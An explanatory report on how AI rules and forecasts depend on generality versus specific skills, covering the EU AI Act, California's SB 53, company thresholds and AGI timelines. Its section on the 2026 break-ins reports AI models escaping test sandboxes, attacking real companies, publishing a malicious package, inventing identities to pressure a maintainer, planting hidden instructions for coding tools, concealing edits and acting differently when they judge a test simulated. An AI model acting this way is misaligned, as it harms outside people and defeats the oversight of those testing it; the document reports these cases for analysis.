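Aguirre's tiers are a proposal, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already makes a developer's duties depend on how general its model is. Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can do many different things well enough, and a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it is also among the most capable. The large AI companies' safety policies instead set thresholds for particular skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

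### The EU's two steps

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is mainly a test of breadth, but the word "competently" adds a minimum standard of performance. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform or how well, and the Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

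The second step adds a higher standard of performance. A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. This step excludes even a highly skilled narrow program because, under the Act, only general-purpose models can pose systemic risk.

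The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A model could therefore stop having high-impact capabilities just because its competitors overtook it, even though it could help someone do as much harm as before.

### Computation as a stand-in for both measures

Many developers have to find out whether the Act covers them, so the Commission wanted a test that is simple to apply. It chose the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for language models is

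$$C \approx 6ND$$

where:

- $C$ is the training computation in FLOP.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments or other small pieces of data that the model learns from.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach that level after the same number of tokens.

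The formula treats all tokens alike, so 17 trillion tokens of varied web pages count the same as 17 trillion tokens of chess games. Only the condition on output relates much to breadth. The Commission included that condition because a model that generates language can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

The Act therefore defines its categories by generality and performance but mostly sorts models by a single measure, computation. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors of generality", capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Computation may be a tolerable proxy for ordinary language models, whose scores on different tests largely rise and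 fall together, but it is a bad one for specialised models.

Developers can contest a model's classification as general-purpose or as one of the most advanced. A model above $10^{23}$ FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below that level can qualify if it is unusually general. A developer whose model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption.

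### Large models that are too narrow to count

The guidelines illustrate the exception with invented models, most of which took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold. The answers for the specialised models assume that each can do only the task in the table:

| Model | Passes the test of computation and output? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied text | Yes | Probably |
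| Speech transcriber | Yes | No |
| Generator of speech from text | Yes | No |
| Generator of songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Chess or video game player | No | No |
| Weather model | No | No |

The chess and weather models fail the simple test because they produce the wrong kind of output. The transcriber and the song generator pass but are still too narrow, so someone has to judge their breadth directly, which the test was meant to avoid.

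That judgement can be hard to make consistently. The Commission says text-to-image models may count as general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of images for many tasks. It considers the song generator too narrow, although songs also vary a great deal. By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2023 table lists the image generator DALL-E 2 as narrow.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission says it may later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The framework that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote for the Commission's research centre would be one way to do this.

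### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes delayed the rules for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. They did not change the test for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July, still contains the $10^{25}$ threshold and shows no amendment to it.

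The thresholds may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the computing threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Meanwhile, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

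### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also defines the models it covers in two steps. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definitions. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

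The EU's first step depends on what a model can do, while California's depends partly on what its developer designed it to do. California's definitions also include no standard of performance, so a model above the limit is a frontier model even if it performs poorly. Under the EU's rules, a developer could argue that such a model isn't among the most advanced. California's limit is ten times the EU's limit for systemic risk, so fewer models reach it.

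Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledges that foundation models outside these limits, whether from smaller companies or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. That warning covers only foundation models, so it doesn't address dangerous narrow ones.

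### Company thresholds for single skills

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version effective since 8 July, has dangerous-capability thresholds for weapons and for automated research. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the highest one for cyberattack. Some examples are:

| Company | Field | A model reaches the threshold if |
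|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with a serious chance of catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| OpenAI | Cyberattack | With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |

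Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate thresholds for each field, called "critical capability levels". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its own framework.

These thresholds don't mention breadth, but some would be hard to reach without it. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Such a system would have to plan, write code, interpret results and choose what to try next, so it could hardly be as narrow as a chess program.

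The other alternative is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for ninefold progress overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. This condition measures the pace of a whole field rather than the skill of one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

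The policy also covers automated research in energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It considers AI research easier to assess, and reasons that speeding it up could very quickly lead to all the other dangers. On that view, AI research deserves special attention because it can produce many other skills.

### A narrow model that designs viruses

Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on genetic sequences. The model designs proteins and viruses as well as the world's best specialists, but it can't hold a conversation or do anything else.

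The EU's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't cover the model that outputs genetic sequences, which most resembles the weather model in the guidelines. It would be too narrow even if genetic sequences counted as text, which someone might argue because the Commission counts computer code as text. Training it with a thousand times as much computation wouldn't change this. The Commission also couldn't designate it as a systemic risk, because that power covers only general-purpose models. SB 53 wouldn't cover it either, because the model wasn't designed for generality of output.

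Anthropic's thresholds might cover a model that can design a dangerous virus but can't help produce or release it, depending on which part of making a weapon is hardest. A science student with the design would still have to produce and release the virus, so the model alone probably wouldn't meet the threshold for people with basic training. The threshold for new weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would cross this threshold if such a team could do everything except the design, but not if only a few hundred people in the world could manage the production or release.

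But Anthropic's policy applies only to Anthropic. If a university or small biotechnology company without such a policy built the model, neither the general-purpose rules nor a company threshold would apply. Other laws, such as those on dangerous pathogens, might still restrict what people did with the model's designs.

Whether the rules apply could also depend on how the laboratory builds the model. The Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's life. If the laboratory gave a general language model extra training in biology, the model would probably still be general-purpose, with the same skill at designing viruses as the narrow model. A general chatbot that operates the narrow model as a tool would also be within the rules. The Commission advises developers who contest a systemic-risk classification to describe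 the tools they expect a model to use, so it might learn of the skill that way.

### A broad model of middling skill

Suppose a company uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a language model that can do almost any desk-based task about as well as an average adult, but has no expertise in weapons, hacking or research. Another company uses 200 times as much computation, but wastes most of it and produces a model of the same ability.

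| Rule | Narrow virus designer | Broad model, $10^{24}$ FLOP | Broad model, $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| EU, systemic risk | Misses | Almost certainly misses | Catches, unless the developer successfully contests it |
| SB 53, frontier model | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | Catches if design is the scarce skill | Misses | Misses |

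The two broad models have the same abilities, but their developers have different duties because computation measures the resources used in training, not the abilities that result. The wasteful company has the heaviest duties in the table. The virus designer is probably the most dangerous of the three models, but its developer has no duties under the laws' generality tests.

This is a harsh test of those laws because few developers would spend so much on an average model. The narrow model is a more serious case because it would remain outside the definitions even with extra computation, better tests or a lower threshold.

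### The case for regulating generality

The main argument for rules that turn on generality is that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general model. A regulator who lists dangerous skills may leave one out, and the list needs frequent revision. Anthropic, for example, split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025 and revised the one for new weapons in May 2026. A duty that covers every sufficiently general model applies even if nobody predicted the particular danger.

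General models also end up in many other companies' products. A firm that builds a medical or legal service on a chatbot needs to know what the underlying model can do, partly to meet its own obligations under the Act. It is more efficient for the original developer to document the model once than for each customer to investigate it separately. A flaw in the model can also spread to all of those products, which is much less of a danger with narrow models that have few users. This is a good argument for the EU's basic duties, which mostly require developers to pass on information.

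Computation also has the practical advantage that developers plan it before training starts, so they can tell a regulator in advance that a model will cross a threshold. Until there is a model to test, they can only forecast its skill at designing viruses. However, this supports using computation as a warning. A regulator could use it to decide which models to test for particular skills, whether or not those models are general.

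### The case for regulating specific skills

Different harmful acts require different precautions. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It recommends closer monitoring and limits on access to guard against sabotage by a model inside an AI company. Knowing that a model is general does little to help a developer choose among these precautions. Rules about specific skills can also cover dangerous narrow models without restricting harmless broad ones.

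Rules that turn on one skill are hard to apply because the skill is hard to measure. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed its thresholds. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Counting the operations used to train a model is much easier, but the count is less relevant.

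Company thresholds also depend on the company's willingness to act on them. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. This is a weakness of voluntary policies, not of skill thresholds, since a legislature could write the same thresholds into law.

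The two approaches are already combined for large general models. GovAI says that company frameworks were a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's Act. Under these laws, generality and computation determine which developers have the heaviest duties, and those developers must then assess more specific dangers. A law could also cover the virus designer by making expert skill in a listed field sufficient by itself, much as Aguirre would make an exception for an expert virology system. Legislators would then have to choose the fields in advance, and small laboratories would need a way to test for skills that even Anthropic finds hard to rule out.

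## How the definition of AGI moves its forecast date

Legislators who want rules in force before dangerous AI systems arrive usually rely on forecasts of AGI, but the central dates of these forecasts range from 2027 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes part of this spread to forecasters using different definitions of AGI, and lists eight. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level, another requires it to do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as the best professionals, and a third requires an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

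Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A system can exist in a laboratory well before many people use it, and the economy may take even longer to change. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasters, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often disagree too.

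### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

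"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the averaged forecast gave that a 50% chance only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

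The forecast date for automating every job is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, since jobs consist of tasks and machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. The order of the questions may have mattered, because people asked to date the automation of all jobs had first considered four particular occupations and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may have been thinking of physical work or, despite the instructions, of adoption.

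One chapter of the RAND review, which language models drafted and people checked, misstates the survey's first target as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, a definition from an older survey. If respondents had been asked about that definition, the gap would be much less puzzling, because "most" and "typical" require far less than "every" and "better".

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecast. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and their answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues report that such effects are usually 10 to 15 years. A ten-year gap between forecasts for two definitions could therefore be due to wording alone.

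The survey is also old. GPT-4 was among the newest models when it was conducted, and respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those prizes, came about three years later. The survey's 2047 date was already 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, and the same researchers might well give an even earlier date now.

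### Two sets of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each lists four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them:

| Kind of test | Weak AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test of the kind held for the Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
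| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Technical skill | The 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test |
| Game or physical task | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembling a model car from written instructions |

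Both questions require breadth because they test four different kinds of ability. The stronger question mostly adds depth in the first three rows, while its model car task adds breadth by requiring robotics. The MMLU test measures depth and breadth separately, with a 90% average for depth and a 75% minimum for breadth.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the stronger kind. The gap of about three years can't be attributed to depth or breadth alone, because the stronger definition requires more of both.

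The weak question shows how a single test can delay the date of AGI after the others have been passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in a February post Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed and only the Atari game as outstanding. Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, so no single system had yet passed all three. The game came out in 1984 and few companies have a commercial reason to test their models on it, so the date of weak AGI may partly depend on when someone decides to try.

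Forecasts can also move by years while the tests stay the same. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus's stronger question was April 2030. By late October it was June 2033, according to the page for the weak question, and it has since moved back to 2030. The first shift, over about eight months, was as large as the present gap between the two questions.

Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting sites to give earlier dates than surveys, because sites need checkable criteria, which are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. A system could pass all eight tests in the table and still be unable to manage a project for a month.

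### Every desk job at the 90th percentile

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding target. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

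- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

The professionals in the comparison are those of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools.

This definition sets separate requirements for performance and generality. On Google DeepMind's 2023 table, a system that met the panel's target would be at least Expert AGI, which begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. But if "most tasks" in the table means a simple majority, the panel's target requires more breadth. A system at the 99th percentile on most tasks would then be Exceptional AGI, but it would miss the panel's target if it couldn't do the work of even one desk-based occupation, such as management.

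The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. Combining the experts' 80% with their dates gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

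The same panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups therefore put AGI about 20 years after a high level of skill at software. This is the closest available comparison of a narrow target with a broad one, but the two differ in more than breadth because the software question, unlike the AGI question, has no 90th-percentile standard and no limit on cost.

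No known study has asked the same forecasters to date AGI under both a single-scale definition and one that measures performance and generality separately. Researchers could do this by giving forecasters a fixed list of tasks and asking when AI will reach the Competent, Expert and Exceptional levels on half of them, on 90% and on all. The answers would show how many years each increase in performance or generality adds to the forecast.

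### The last ability sets the date

Suppose AI reaches the required standard in ability 1 at date $t_1$, in ability 2 at date $t_2$, and so on for $n$ abilities. The date by which it has reached the standard in every ability is

$$T_{\text{every}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

If a definition of AGI requires most of the abilities on a list, the forecast date is when a system is expected to have just over half of them. Changing "most" to "every" moves the date to when the last ability is expected, however early the others arrive.

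*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the research organisation METR, uses nine existing benchmarks to estimate how far apart some AI abilities are. It compares them by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

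These rates show how much "every" can matter. The third skill below is invented. It starts as low as computer use and improves as slowly as Tesla's system, and the target is a 40-hour task:

| Skill | Horizon in March 2025 | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | September 2026 |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | August 2028 |
| Slow skill | 2 minutes | 20 months | 2042 |

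AI would have most of these skills in 2028 but not all of them until 2042. Doubling the speed of software progress would not bring the later date forward unless better software also sped up work on the slowest skill.

METR's newer measurements, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (last updated in May 2026), cover a different range of domains, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The May update added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, twice the best figure when the panel's survey opened a few weeks earlier. METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

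Computer use has probably improved a lot since 2025. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that the best systems of its time solved a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people about two minutes each. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version. The ability that is slowest to develop may be one that nobody measures. METR notes that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

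A definition that requires every ability also delays the forecast date when nobody knows which ability will arrive last. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If their dates are independent, the chance that all ten arrive by then is about one in a thousand. If their dates are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is one in eleven. It stays at 50% only if all ten are certain to arrive together. A forecaster who thinks AI's abilities share one underlying cause should therefore expect the requirement to add little delay.

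### Forecasters who expect every ability soon

Some people expect all the abilities to arrive close together. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier group of forecasters whose median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals and finds that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were about right. This is some evidence that they understand the pace of progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they understand progress on abilities that benchmarks miss.

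| Target | Forecasters | Asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak tests | Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | 2027 |
| Four stronger tests | Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | 2030 |
| Every cognitive task | Forecasters described by AI Futures Project | For the 2025 survey | 2030 |
| 90th percentile in every desk-based occupation | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
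| The same | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every task | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

Three of the groups use a definition close to "every cognitive task" or "every desk job", and their dates range from 2030 to 2050. Differences between the definitions may explain part of that range, but the choice of forecasters probably matters at least as much. Comparing two rows with different forecasters therefore doesn't reliably show the effect of a broader definition.

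Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. If AI can take over most AI research, the remaining abilities could be developed much faster, and the last might arrive soon after the first. Sarma and colleagues describe models in which even partial automation of research has this effect. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to limit the speedup. Skill at AI research is therefore worth forecasting separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, models the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

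Habit may also influence the dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a small study of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. The researchers in 2023 and the experts in 2026 both chose a date 24 years ahead. This could be a coincidence, and the researchers in 2022 chose a date 38 years ahead, which is outside that range.

### Does a jagged frontier make the date meaningless?

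Some AI researchers think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive. If AI's abilities stay jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, no single quantity measures progress toward AGI, and there is no agreed way to combine the separate measures.

Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI remains a coherent target if it means doing all tasks at the level of a human expert, and that a jagged system hasn't yet reached that level everywhere. Requiring all tasks does avoid the dispute over weights, but their reply works only for definitions with that requirement. The RAND review itself mainly uses "most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify how to weight tasks. For a very jagged system, the choice of weights could change the forecast date by years.

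If a definition of AGI requires a system to do all the tasks on a list, adding a task can delay the forecast date but never bring it forward. Sarma and colleagues concede that uneven performance across domains makes progress hard to interpret. A system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%.

A date for "all tasks" is useful to someone who wants to know when AI will do all work at least as well as people, but much less useful to a programmer wondering how long their job will last or a government preparing for a particular harm. AI may acquire the skills that matter to them decades before it acquires the last one, so they would learn more from forecasts of those skills, such as the panel's dates for eight-hour software tasks.

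## When harm needs one skill and when it needs many

A ladder puts every danger at the same date, when AI's overall level becomes high enough. A capability profile can date each ability separately, so the timing of a danger depends on the abilities it requires. A harm that needs only AI's best ability comes earlier than the ladder suggests, and one that needs many abilities together usually comes later.

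### Ten abilities and one average

Suppose an AI system has ten abilities, which start at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each rises by 10 points a year without limit and becomes harmful at 100. The average starts at 55 and reaches 100 after 4.5 years. The strongest ability starts at 100, while the weakest takes nine years to get there.

A harm that requires several abilities becomes possible when the last of them reaches 100. If it requires $m$ abilities picked at random from the ten, the average wait in years is

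$$\bar{T} = \frac{11m}{m+1} - 1$$

| Abilities the harm requires | Average wait | Chance that the harm becomes possible before the average reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | 50% |
| 2 | 6.3 years | 22% |
| 3 | 7.25 years | 8% |
| 6 | 8.4 years | 0% |
| 10 | 9 years | 0% |

For harms that need one ability, the ladder's date of 4.5 years is right on average but can be badly wrong for a particular harm, because one is possible immediately and another only after nine years. For harms that need three abilities, the ladder's date is usually too early.

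Each of these waits is for a single harm. If there are ten harms, each requiring its own random set of three abilities, the first becomes possible after about 4.2 years on average, slightly before the ladder's date. Someone worried about any disaster at all should therefore expect an earlier date than someone worried about a particular one.

Waiting for the weakest ability to catch up would be a poor precaution, because by the time it reaches 100, the average is 145 and the strongest ability is at 190. For a very uneven system, judging by the worst performance gives a later warning than judging by the average or the best. Coey (2026) makes the same point about real systems in *On Jaggedness*.

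Some harms depend on a missing ability as well as a strong one. Coey's example is a system that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging what a user intends. In the ten-ability model, such a danger begins when the harmful ability reaches 100 and ends when the protective one does. If the harmful ability reaches 100 first, the danger lasts 3.7 years on average. Because this danger goes away as the system improves, a ladder can't represent it.

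The model assumes that all abilities grow at the same rate, that nobody helps the system, and that no ability can substitute for another. But if a person can supply whichever of the three required abilities the system is worst at, the average wait falls from 7.25 years to 4.5. If the person can supply only one particular ability, which may not be the system's weakest, it falls only to 6.3.

Coey describes this kind of teamwork with a formula for jobs in which every task matters:

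$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(q_i^{H},\ q_i^{AI}\right)$$

Here $q_i^{H}$ and $q_i^{AI}$ are how well the person and the AI do task $i$, and whoever is better does it. Coey uses the formula for economic output, but it applies to harm too. With invented chances of success at three steps, it gives:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
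| AI alone | 10% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Person and AI | 80% | 90% | 60% | 43% |

Neither is very dangerous alone, but together they succeed nearly half the time. The formula assumes that the job splits into separate steps and that the person knows which ones to hand over. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy for that.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems several times while developers were testing their hacking skill. Hacking looks like a harm that needs only one skill, but the models also used other abilities in these break-ins.

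OpenAI disclosed the first case, its models' breach of Hugging Face, on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Anthropic searched its own records and by September had found four incidents. In each, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

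Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

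Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found that a fictional company's setup instructions for employees included installing a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to pay for a number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to enter the company's database.

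The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

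In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into accepting the code. It also sent people harmful files and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. When someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent posted public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

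The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour. In October, AISI (2026) said the incident had caused no real-world harm.

### Mostly broad competence, not a spike

OpenAI's case looks most like a spike, because finding an unknown flaw takes rare expertise. The incidents Anthropic described in July involved ordinary hacking, in which its models got in through weak passwords and unprotected pages and found no complex flaws. A model could do this without approaching OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

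Mythos 5 got as far as it did by persisting and by moving between very different tasks. It wrote software, opened accounts, looked for money, invented people and tried to persuade a stranger. A program as narrow as Deep Blue could not have done all this, however good it was at finding flaws. These incidents are therefore stronger evidence that broad competence is dangerous than that exceptional skill in one area is. But because all the models involved were general, we can't tell from the incidents how much damage a narrow hacking program would have done.

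The models also seemed to have a serious gap in judgement. In its written reasoning during the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. In AISI's case, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

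However, a lack of ability only partly explains this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. In three of 25 attempts, it continued even though its notes included an instruction not to attack. In July, Anthropic had called its own incidents closer to an operational failure, but in September it concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

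Capability profiles leave out tendencies like this one, which made a large difference in Anthropic's own simulation of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though nothing suggests that they were worse at hacking. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

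The level at which an ability becomes harmful also depends on the people who could stop it. The ten-ability model fixes that level at 100, but a less careful maintainer might have accepted Mythos 5's code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### AI research as the skill that brings the rest

The assumption that all abilities grow at the same rate could fail because of a single ability. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI becomes superhuman at coding first, and this coding skill then speeds up the research behind every other ability.

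Suppose the ability that starts at 80 in the ten-ability model is AI research. It reaches 100 after two years, and from then on every ability grows three times as fast:

| | Without the speed-up | With the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaches 100 | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Harm needing three random abilities | 7.25 years | 3.75 years |
| Last ability reaches 100 | 9 years | 4.3 years |

All the dates move closer together, so it matters less how many abilities a harm requires. But every date now depends on when one ability, AI research, reaches 100, and the average doesn't show when that will happen. Two systems with the same average could reach that score years apart.

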